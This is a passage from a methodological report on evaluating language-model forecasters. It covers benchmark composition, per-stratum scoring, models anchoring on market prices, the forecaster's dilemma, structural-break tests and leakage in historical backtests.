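Finally, the auditor should count the distinct months in which questions were asked and resolved. A thousand questions from one spring may all depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. A system that assumed one winner of the presidential election would do very well or very badly on most of them. The paper recommends several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date, so that any one election affects only one period.

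### Sources and templates

A benchmark's sources show which kinds of break it could detect. Paleka and colleagues criticize the early ForecastBench as skewed, citing its developers' count, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, the armed-conflict database. That count is now out of date, and it described the bank from which Karger and colleagues drew questions. For each round, they sampled equally from all nine sources, so ACLED's share of the questions asked was closer to one ninth.

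*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and that each half counts equally toward the overall score. If the five data sources still contribute equally, ACLED supplies about 50 of the 500 questions.

A question's template can matter more than its subject. One template is whether a country will have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. In calm times, this is close to a coin toss. When a break comes, a forecaster who gave a 45% chance of an increase gets a score of 0.30 whether riots rise by 5% or triple. The template therefore limits how much a break can hurt the score and does not test whether the forecaster foresaw its size.

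The sports records template has the opposite problem, because the no-change answer is nearly always right. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to update its dataset questions in fall 2026 and to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give points in a range of possible values. Their answers would reveal errors in the size of a predicted change.

Other question sets differ widely in subject and period. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) evaluates models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from Kalshi markets. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MarketLiquid, a set built from heavily traded markets, excluding sports and weather.

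| Question set | Resolution dates | Size | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | Before 11 October 2025 | 1,367 events | 76% sports, 8% entertainment, 7% politics, 9% other |
| MarketLiquid, from Alur and colleagues | 2 April to 23 May 2025 | 322 markets, five dates each | Politics, economics, finance, technology |
| TimeSeek, from Lee and colleagues | October 2025 to January 2026 | 150 markets, five dates each | 30 markets each from politics, sports, economics, science and finance |

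A political or economic break would barely affect Prophet Arena's average, since three quarters of its events are sports. MarketLiquid covers the right subjects, but its 1,610 questions come from seven weeks and may contain only one or two episodes.

### Publishing scores by stratum

Once an auditor has found groups of questions that differ, the remedy is to publish a score for each. TimeSeek is a good model. Lee and colleagues tested ten language models at five points in each market's life, from just after opening to just before closing, with and without web search. They withheld the market's price from the models, then compared the two using a skill score:

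skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive number means the model beat the market. These are the results with search:

| Group of forecasts | Models that beat the market, of 10 | Best model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | 4 | +0.167 |
| Just before closing | 0 | −0.734 |
| Toss-ups (price from 40% to 60%) | 7 | +0.301 |
| Near-certain (price below 10% or above 90%) | 0 | −0.692 |
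| Sports | 2 | +0.294 |
| Economics | 3 | +0.163 |
| Politics | 0 | −0.376 |
| Finance | 0 | −0.217 |

The toss-up result is direct evidence that models can do well on hard questions. A market scores about 0.25 on toss-ups, so the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored roughly 0.175, a large gain. The large negative skill scores on near-certain markets overstate how far the models fell behind. If the market scores 0.01 and the model 0.02, the skill score is −1 although the gap is tiny. Dominus found the same pattern in the much larger ForecastBench data, where the average forecaster did best relative to the market when prices were close to 50%.

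The crowd already knows that a toss-up is uncertain, but it is often confident when a crisis begins. TimeSeek also has some evidence on confident markets. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from a near-certain market by more than 20 points on 81 occasions and won 16 of those disagreements (20%). A price above 90% leaves no room to be 20 points more confident, so Claude could win only when the market was badly wrong. The prices implied that this would happen at most eight times.

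The model's disagreement therefore gave some warning, but with four false alarms for every hit. The sample is small, and the same market can appear in it up to five times. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for any of these groups.

All ten models did worse than the market on politics and finance, the subjects where policy reversals and financial crises would show up. The pattern was different in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which tested four models without search on 25 questions from each of six topics, all from January to July 2025. The models picked the right answer for 84% to 88% of geopolitical questions but only 40% to 56% of financial ones.

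High accuracy in geopolitics may be a sign of calm, since most dramatic events that people ask about don't happen. A no-change baseline for each topic would show whether this is the case, but the paper has none. Its Brier scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 has 88% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics, but if 88% of forecasts are on the right side of 50%, the Brier score can be at most 0.34. The models seem to have sometimes reported the probability that their own answer was right and sometimes the probability of "yes."

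Karkar and Chopra also gave the models news articles, which improved forecasts in finance but mostly worsened them in geopolitics. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. With headlines from April and May, it switched to predicting that they would, overestimating change during a real policy shock.

Scores by stratum can also show a gap that the overall average hides. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 had similar overall scores, 0.183 and 0.192, but scored 0.102 and 0.229 on geopolitics. Only 34 questions were on geopolitics, so a few bad misses could explain much of the gap.

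Subject and price are only proxies for breaks. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists three things that benchmarks do not yet measure: how long a forecaster takes to detect a break, how large its errors are afterward, and how well it recovers. Measuring these requires a separate score for each week or month after the break.

### The dispute over the parity claim

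Good Judgment disputes the claim that machines have caught up with superforecasters on two main grounds. First, the human baseline dates from 2024. The superforecasters answered once and worked largely alone, though they normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and developers have since been able to study the question templates. Second, many of the questions suit machines because they involve data series, whose long histories and clear base rates help a machine more than a person.

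Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but others share these objections. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute raised them too, while also expecting machines to pass the benchmark by 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than machine superiority. On question type, it responds that market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events, and that a machine now leads on those as well. On the old baseline, it points to the new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment replies that another single round would also become outdated, and proposes a continuing contest with questions from real decision-makers.

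FutureEval's new human forecasts support the institute's position. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true in mid-2025, but the lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

For judging performance in a crisis, the baseline's single forecast date is a bigger problem than its age. Dominus reports that the superforecasters' market score comes from 57 resolved questions that they all answered on 21 July 2024. Forecasts from one date can't show how people perform across several breaks, so matching the superforecasters' score is not evidence that an AI would match them in a crisis.

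### Models that copy the crowd

ForecastBench gives entrants in its main tournament a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. On market questions, the institute's own test models had a median index score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest to a convincing lead over that price, but with hundreds of entries tested, a few good results are likely by chance.

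A forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree. Some systems also have skill of their own. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, Alur and colleagues' model with search scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). This was a backtest, so leakage may have helped the model a little.

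Copying matters more in a crisis than it does on average, because a copied forecast misses whatever the crowd misses, and there is nothing to copy in the first hours of an emergency, before anyone has opened a market. An auditor should therefore run each system twice, with and without market prices, and block prediction-market sites from its searches in the second run, as Alur and colleagues did. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring systems on how much they outperform the crowd, so copying earns no credit.

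Good Judgment argues that a machine anchored to markets will overreact when markets do. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply and implied that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. But a no-change baseline would have done equally well here, and it would have been wrong if the Fed had stopped. This one favorable example therefore can't show whether the superforecasters judged the situation well or were just slow to update.

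### Whether 2024 to 2026 was calm

One reply to the whole concern is that these benchmarks ran through turbulent years. MarketLiquid's seven weeks fell during the tariff shock of 2025. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 on those questions, compared with 0.108 on the original ForecastBench set. It did worse than the market, which scored 0.111, but it did not collapse as forecaster A did. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that forecasters who score well on calm questions would fail disastrously in turbulent periods. The evidence is limited because the two sets differ in subject as well as period, and many of the markets may have had nothing to do with tariffs.

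ForecastBench may also have become less easy. By Dominus's figures, the market's average Brier score on ForecastBench questions rose 37% between April and August 2026, from about 0.056 to 0.077. Events may have become less predictable, or harder questions with longer horizons may have resolved.

A benchmark drawn from a turbulent period can still be mostly calm. Questions about sports results, for example, don't depend on tariffs. People also tend to write questions about a crisis after it has begun, so those questions test continuation and recovery more than onset. But developers can deliberately choose harder questions. FutureSearch says that very few questions in its dataset can be forecast by extending a historical trend, although it is describing its own product. Given the history of the period, s could be well above zero, but the auditor still has to count questions.

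### Whether rare crises should count for little

Another reply is that a benchmark with few crises is realistic. If breaks affect 1% of the questions a user will face, a test where they affect 1% of the questions gives the right average, and A is the better forecaster.

This holds if every error harms the user about equally. Suppose an error on a break question does L times as much harm as the same error on a calm one. With s at 1%, A's advantage on calm questions comes to 0.99 × 0.01, and B's advantage on break questions comes to 0.01 × 0.30 × L. B becomes the better choice once L passes 3.3.

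A shop that forecasts weekly sales may lose similar amounts in most weeks and can reasonably choose A. A bank regulator or a relief agency, whose losses come mostly in crises, could easily have an L of 50 and should choose B. No single average suits both users, but each can do this calculation if the benchmark publishes its calm and break scores separately.

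## Choosing which breaks to test on

Publishing a separate break score requires choosing a set of breaks. Ranking forecasters by the probability they gave to well-known crises favors whoever predicts disaster most often, even if they cannot tell when one will come.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a crisis begins in five of 100 months. An alarmist gives a 60% chance of a crisis every month. A calibrated forecaster, whose probabilities match how often events happen, gives 5%. In the five crisis months, the alarmist's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the calibrated forecaster's is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, where lower is better. Over all 100 months, the alarmist scores 0.35 and the calibrated forecaster 0.05. Testing only on the crisis months would therefore rank the alarmist higher despite its much worse overall score, and would give a perfect score to a forecaster who said 100% every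 month.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that checking forecasts only after a disaster makes honest forecasters look bad and gives them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part, an "extremist" knew it but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast, and a third forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The table includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold of a numerical outcome. Lower is better in every column.

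| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution only | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Asking for full probability distributions does not remove the problem, because the ranking also reverses under the CRPS.

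The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models on US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose coefficients and volatility could drift had the best CRPS for growth one quarter ahead, 0.292 against 0.330 for a simpler model that kept both fixed. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. Skill doesn't normally improve at longer horizons, so the way the quarters were selected is a better explanation.

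The dilemma weakens as events become more predictable. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster won even on extreme outcomes once the predictable part was large enough. Likewise, over the 100 months, a forecaster who saw each crisis coming and gave it a 70% chance would score 0.09 on the crisis months and beat the alarmist. But the onset of a war or recession is rarely that predictable.

Separate calm and break scores have the same weakness if someone reads only the break score. Forecaster B, who beat A on break questions, may have seen the breaks coming or may just predict change more often. A tester has to consider both scores, weighting them by a realistic share of breaks.

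### Selecting on what people knew beforehand

The remedy is to choose cases using only information available before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues show that it is sound to group cases by forecast but not by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains why with supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have overestimated all of them. If the tester instead takes all the items with a forecast of ten, their average sales should be close to ten.

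For the same reason, testers can select months by any warning sign that forecasters could have seen. Suppose rapid credit growth flags 20 of the 100 months, and four of the five crises begin in those 20. A third forecaster notices the sign and says 20% in flagged months and 1.25% in the others.

| Forecaster | 5 crisis months | 20 flagged months | All 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
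| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 20% if flagged, 1.25% if not | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Scoring the forecasters on the flagged months ranks them correctly and concentrates the test on risky periods. One in five flagged months contains a crisis, compared with one in 20 months overall.

Useful rules include:

- a warning indicator passing a set level, such as a fall in a country's foreign reserves
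- unusually fast growth in credit, house prices or infections
- high uncertainty, such as wide disagreement among forecasters or a crowd forecast between 20% and 80%

The tester then has to keep every case that meets the rule, including near misses in which nothing broke. The tester needs the 16 flagged months without a crisis to identify an alarmist forecaster. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is a real example of a near miss for questions about interest rates, because the Federal Reserve kept raising rates afterward.

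Some institutions have applied a suitable rule. From 2009 to 2024, the World Health Organization declared eight international health emergencies: one each for swine flu, polio, Zika and COVID-19, and two each for Ebola and mpox. Only COVID-19 shut down much of the world economy. A test that starts from all eight declarations therefore includes seven cases in which a forecast of a global shutdown would have been wrong.

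Near misses also matter for forecasts made after the onset. A structural break has to last, so a tester who collects only true breaks will drop the spikes that faded. Suppose clashes on a border jump ten times, and four of the jumps last more than three months. Two forecasters estimate the chance that each jump will last that long. One always says 90%, and the other correctly says 40%. On the four lasting jumps, they score 0.01 and 0.36 respectively, where lower is better. On all ten jumps, they score 0.49 and 0.24.

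Hindsight can still bias a rule for choosing breaks. A tester who remembers 2008 will naturally think of mortgage debt as a warning sign. It is safer to use a threshold published before the test period, or to design the rule on older crises and apply it to newer ones. The tester should also use each indicator as first published, because statistical agencies revise their figures. Lerch and colleagues did this with growth and inflation data, giving the models only the figures available in each quarter.

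No rule will catch every break. In the example, one crisis in five began without warning. The test therefore also needs a random sample of unflagged months to cover breaks that come as a surprise. If the record is complete, like the measles cohort discussed in the section on simulated worlds, there is no need to select breaks.

Testers should publish their rule for choosing breaks and the full list of cases before running any forecaster. In a live test, they can open a standard set of questions on the day an event meets the rule. This also offsets people's tendency to write questions about a crisis only once it is under way.

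### Three tests for dating a break

A tester still needs to know when, and whether, the process changed. Economists have three standard kinds of test.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | A data series, an equation and one suspected date | Whether the equation's coefficients differ before and after that date |
| Bai and Perron | A data series, an equation, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum distance between them | The number of breaks, their estimated dates and the coefficients between them |
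| Giacomini and Rossi | A series of forecast errors and a date that divides it | Whether the errors after the date are larger than those before |

**The Chow test** fits an equation once to the whole period and once to each side of the suspected date. It then checks how much the split reduces the squared errors. Take six months of border clashes before the jump from 10 to 16 and six months after. One average for all 12 months leaves squared errors totaling 156, and separate averages leave 48. The test statistic is

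F = (156 − 48) / (48 / 10) = 22.5

The 10 is the number of months minus 2, one for each average. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 5 about one time in 20, so the evidence for a break is strong.

That calculation is valid only if the tester chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown because output slowed afterward. A standard Chow test at 1974 therefore can't establish that anything changed. A significant result can also come from a break at another date, since that would also make the data before and after the tested date differ.

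One solution is to test every possible date, take the largest statistic and require a higher value to declare a break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, did this with US growth from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, which would give a p-value of about 0.0003 if the date had been known in advance. Allowing for the search raised the p-value to 0.008, and a simulation suited to small samples raised it to 0.106, which is too high to establish a break.

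**Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method** finds several breaks when their dates are unknown. It fits the equation to each stretch of the series under every permitted set of cuts, then selects the set with the smallest total squared error. Adding a cut always reduces the error at least a little, so further tests check whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce.

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that testing for one break at a time can stop too early, especially when a second break reverses the first. A temporary crisis follows this pattern. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit. The method also cannot isolate a crisis shorter than the minimum distance set between breaks.

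Estimated break dates can be very imprecise. Hansen's best estimate for a break in US growth was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. The evidence that growth became less volatile in the early 1980s was much stronger, with the variance falling from 14.8 to 4.9. Even so, one interval for that date covered six months and the other covered 13 years. More decades of data don't help much, since only the observations near a break show when it happened.

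**The forecast breakdown test** (Giacomini and Rossi, *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, 2009) is based on errors instead of coefficients. The tester subtracts the average error in the period used to fit the model from each later error. These differences, called surprise losses, should average about zero if the model still works as well as before.

For the forecaster that keeps predicting 10 clashes, the average squared error rises from 4 to 40, so the average surprise loss is 36. That is about 3.4 standard errors above zero if we ignore uncertainty in the earlier average, but six months is too short for a reliable test.

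*Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) points out that the test works even when the forecaster's equation was wrong from the start, because it needs only the errors. A tester can therefore apply the same comparison to a language model, which has no simple equation to examine. But using the training cutoff as the dividing date can mislead, because if the model has memorized outcomes from before the cutoff, its errors will rise afterward even if the world hasn't changed.

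A forecaster's errors may grow only because events have become noisier, as Casini and Perron warn, so larger errors do not prove that its method has stopped working. Giacomini and Rossi found that forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment and similar measures broke down. They linked the breakdown both to inflation's volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy. Comparing the forecaster with a no-change baseline over the same dates helps separate these explanations, because extra noise will raise the baseline's errors too.

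The test also loses power when the dividing date is wrong. If errors rise two years after that date, two years of normal errors dilute the average. Later versions search over possible dates. Casini and Perron describe a version for short crises that divides the later period into blocks and compares neighboring ones. In simulations, it detected brief breakdowns better than the original test.

### Dates that nobody knew at the time

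All three methods use data from after the break. A tester in 2026 can use them to find that a process changed in March 2020, but a forecaster in April 2020 had only a few weeks of new data. In the border example, one high month was not enough to distinguish a break from noise.

Official dates can take even longer to be announced. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A tester who opens the "recession" questions in December 2007 is using information that became available a year later.

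Searches for unknown break dates are also weak near the end of the data, where a forecaster most needs them. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the series from the search. In the US growth data, that would end the search in about 2004, so it could not identify a break in 2008 even with data up to 2011.

Testers should record both the estimated date of each change and the date of the first public evidence of it. Errors counted from the change show how much the break hurt accuracy, while those counted from the first public evidence show how slowly the forecaster responded to information it could have had. Testers can use a late statistical estimate of the break date to sort results afterward, but they should not use it to choose the test questions.

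Testers also need to record changes in measurement. In the US growth data, revisions to the official figures in 1992 and 1996 greatly increased the uncertainty in two of the models. A tester could easily mistake this effect for a break in the economy.

### Using language models to propose dates

Language models can help find candidate break dates in documents. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the minutes of consecutive Federal Reserve meetings from 2010 to 2024 and flag major policy changes. A Chow-style test then compared how 14 financial and economic series behaved in the 90 days before and after each proposed date. The paper also tested the reverse process, in which statistical methods proposed dates and the language model judged whether the minutes could explain them.

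The researchers compared the results with a list of 26 policy changes. Dates proposed from the minutes matched 20 of them, 18 to the exact day. The best purely statistical method matched 17, but its dates were usually weeks off. Combining the two approaches matched 23 or 24 but produced more false alarms.

Every date proposed from the minutes passed the statistical check, so the check filtered nothing out. Each side of a date had about 63 days of data, while splitting the model added 315 coefficients and other quantities to estimate. Yi and colleagues used a simulation to correct the p-values, but acknowledge that the correction does not restore the test's power to detect breaks and that the test also responds to changes in volatility.

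The scoring was also generous, because a proposed date counted as a match if it fell within 90 days of an event, and about 63% of all days in the period did. Chance could explain many of the loose matches, but not 18 exact ones. GPT-5.5 drafted the list of events and the researchers checked it against official sources, but the list may still favor changes that language models easily recognize.

This is a promising way to draft a list of past policy breaks, but the evidence does not show that it would work in real time. The Federal Reserve publishes its minutes three weeks after a meeting, and the check needs another 90 days of data. Claude may also have remembered the policy changes from its training. A market crisis that no policy document mentions would be missing from the list.

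### A template for an episode

Each episode should have the same four phases, with a starting rule that the tester could have applied on the day.

| Phase | When it starts | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A case meets the selection rule | Will monthly clashes exceed 14 within three months? |
| Onset | The first public evidence of a change appears | How many clashes will there be next month? |
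| During | The measure has stayed past a set level for a set time | Will clashes exceed 14 again next month? |
| Recovery | The measure starts to fall back, or steadies at a new level | Will clashes be below 12 in six months? |

A near miss may never get past the first phase, but it still counts as a case, and forecasters should answer the same opening questions about it as about a real break. Repeating some questions in every phase shows when errors rise and whether they fall again. Recovery does not require clashes to return to their old level, since they may stay near 16.

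Every episode also needs matched calm windows, which are periods that did not meet the selection rule but have the same kinds of question, data source and horizon. Comparing a forecaster's results in the episode and the calm windows shows whether it did badly because of the break or because the questions were hard. The tester should draw the windows at random and keep any in which a break unexpectedly begins, since dropping those would again select on the outcome.

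The test's mix of crisis and calm months has to reflect how common each is. In a test with five of each, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while the calibrated 5% forecaster scores a worse 0.45. The tester can correct an unrepresentative mix by weighting the months. If the sample contains all 20 flagged months but only eight of the 80 unflagged ones, each unflagged month should count ten times in the overall average.

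Finally, the episodes should come from different domains and have different causes. A set might include an epidemic, a war, a bank run and a change of trade policy. Some should begin with a sudden shock, some with a government decision and some with a slow build-up. A forecaster that handles announced policy changes well may still miss a bank run, which can start without any announcement. The causes should also be independent. Pandemic deaths, the 2020 recession and the fall in oil demand cover three subjects but count as one episode because they share a cause. A later section covers the statistical question of how many episodes are enough.

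## Running a backtest across past crises without revealing the outcome

To backtest a forecaster on the 2008 financial crisis, a tester might start in May 2008 and repeat five steps:

1. Fix the as-of date and list what was public by then.
2. Freeze the evidence, so that the forecaster sees only documents and figures from before that date.
3. Ask the questions and record the forecasts.
4. Score the forecasts against the outcomes.
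5. Move the date forward by a set interval, such as three months, and add whatever came out in the meantime.

*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends a rolling test of this kind for models that predict share returns. The test suits statistical models because an analyst can refit them at each date using only earlier data. A language model's training data usually covers the crisis and much of what people later wrote about it, so its forecasts may reflect the outcome even if the tester makes no mistakes. The steps of the test can also reveal the outcome in several ways.

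### Fixing the as-of date

The as-of date has to be a day, not a month, because official figures come out on particular days. On 1 October 2008, for example, the public did not know the US unemployment rate for September, which the government published two days later.

Language models are unreliable about which figures were available on a given date. In the Federal Reserve study *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 to imagine each day in a 60-week period from January 2014 and name the latest month for which figures were available. They asked ten times for each imagined day about each of 13 US indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named figures that had not yet come out. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the combined figure was higher because the errors fell on different days. Even more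 often, the model made the opposite mistake and cited old figures when newer ones were available.

A tester should therefore give the forecaster a dated list of the latest figures instead of relying on its memory of the calendar.

### Freezing the evidence

Many testers let the forecaster search the web with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well such filters work. They took about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model then rated each page for information from after that day.

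| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |
| Pages with later information, as-of dates in 2021 | 46% | 47% |
| Pages with later information, as-of dates in 2025 | 27% | 28% |

The model's ratings matched human ratings exactly for 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were small. Older as-of dates had more leakage, probably because the pages had more time to change. If so, a backtest of 2008 would have more leakage than any of the dates tested.

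The later information reached the pages in four ways:

- **Updates.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other articles.** A 2016 article carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

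Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suspect, but cannot prove, that today's search engine ranks old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for news about American banks in 2007 might likewise put the few early warnings at the top.

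*OracleProto* (2026), a system for backtesting language models, tries to prevent leaks by filtering search results for facts from after the cutoff. In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 1.37% still contained such a fact. If leaks are independent, a forecaster who reads 20 results has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one. The filter also removes schedules and speculation about later events, which people could have read at the time and which are especially useful when a crisis is approaching.

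Filtering can also overstate the forecaster's accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version of an updated article may have been misleading. Someone forecasting at the time would have had to deal with that version, but the backtested system never receives it.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend a frozen collection instead, made up of pages saved before the outcome, though they did not test one. FutureSearch has built such a collection but notes that it still uses live Google rankings to choose among the saved pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older search model, and accept that this may find worse documents. For 2008, a frozen collection would have to come from newspaper and web archives, which have gaps, so a poor result could reflect missing documents rather than poor forecasting.

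Numerical data need the same treatment. In January 2009, the US government estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By 2011, it had revised that figure to 8.9%. A forecaster who sees the second figure in a backtest set in February 2009 learns how severe the recession was, which nobody knew at the time. Company accounts are also revised. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues cite research showing that many databases no longer hold the original figures.

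Old share prices can also hint at the outcome, because data providers adjust them for later stock splits. A very low adjusted price suggests that the company went on to do well. Archives such as the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED and the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set supply economic figures as first published.

### Asking the questions

A forecaster that knows it is in a backtest can infer the answer to some questions from the questions themselves. Suppose a tester in 2026 sets the as-of date to 2010 and asks whether any country will leave the euro by 2040. The tester can grade the question in 2026 only if a country has already left, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that it made at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, trivial.

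These shares may understate the problem for a crisis test. A question with a distant deadline usually resolves early because something dramatic happened, so the leak is likely to be most common among questions about structural breaks. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions they could have resolved by now whatever the outcome, but this removes many long-range questions.

Writing questions from later news causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues describe a question from one dataset that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand: whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. They judged that more than 90% of the dataset's questions were similarly overspecific, and even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy. Adding altered versions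 of the questions with the opposite answer helps only partly, since the details still come from the news.

People who write questions from later news also miss some that forecasters might have asked before the crisis. In August 2008, an analyst might well have asked what Lehman Brothers would earn in 2009. Someone writing questions from 2009 news probably wouldn't, because the bank had collapsed.

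Questions are less likely to reveal the outcome if people asked them at the time, or if the tester applies one template to every bank or country on a list drawn up before the crisis. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists about US growth, inflation and unemployment every quarter, provides a fixed set of questions and human forecasts for 2008 and 2020. To check for remaining clues, the tester can train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the wording alone. If it does much better than always giving the most common answer, the wording gives away information about the outcomes.

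### Scoring and moving the date forward

The tester has to decide in advance which published figure will settle each question. A forecast that output would shrink at a 4% rate in the last quarter of 2008 looks excellent against the first estimate but poor against the 2011 revision. The first estimate is usually the better choice, because forecasters at the time expected to be judged by it.

When a backtest moves through several dates, questions from a later round can reveal the answers to an earlier one. A question set in November 2008 about how the government will spend its bank rescue fund tells a forecaster answering as of August that there will be a rescue. Each date therefore needs a fresh session. If the system learns from its mistakes between rounds, it should see only outcomes that were public by the new date. Fu also recommends an embargo, a gap between periods that keeps out commentary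 written after the event.

Testers can leak the outcome themselves by adjusting the system's instructions until it does well on the 2008 crisis. They should adjust the instructions using one crisis and report the score on another.

### What language models remember about past crises

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured GPT-4o's memory directly by giving it the name of an economic series and a date and asking for the value. They also showed it front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they appeared. The model's training ended in October 2023.

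| | Before the training cutoff | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unemployment rate (percentage points) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Average error, GDP growth (percentage points) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Headlines placed in the right month and year | 90.4% | 20.7% |

The economic figures after the cutoff cover only 17 months, but the drop in accuracy is too large to be chance. A model that can recall unemployment to within 0.03 points can answer from memory instead of forecasting.

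A model's memory of later events can also change how it interprets documents written before them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might label the article optimistic, while one also trained on text about the crash might label it negative.

Models' memory of past data is uneven, however. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled inflation and unemployment well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP. When they asked for GDP growth as first published, its answers were best explained as a mix of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. Such a model can bring revisions into a backtest even when the tester has excluded them from the data.

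They also tested whether knowledge of later data affected the model's estimates of past growth. They told the model to ignore later data and asked it for growth in each quarter. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each additional percentage point of surprise was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. This relationship appeared only after they controlled for recent growth and the professional forecasts, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

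In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check that works for any date in a backtest. They gave a model the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, asked for a forecast a year ahead, and told it to use no other knowledge from the previous three years or later. They then repeated the request with the same figures but the date changed to February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should make the same forecasts both times.

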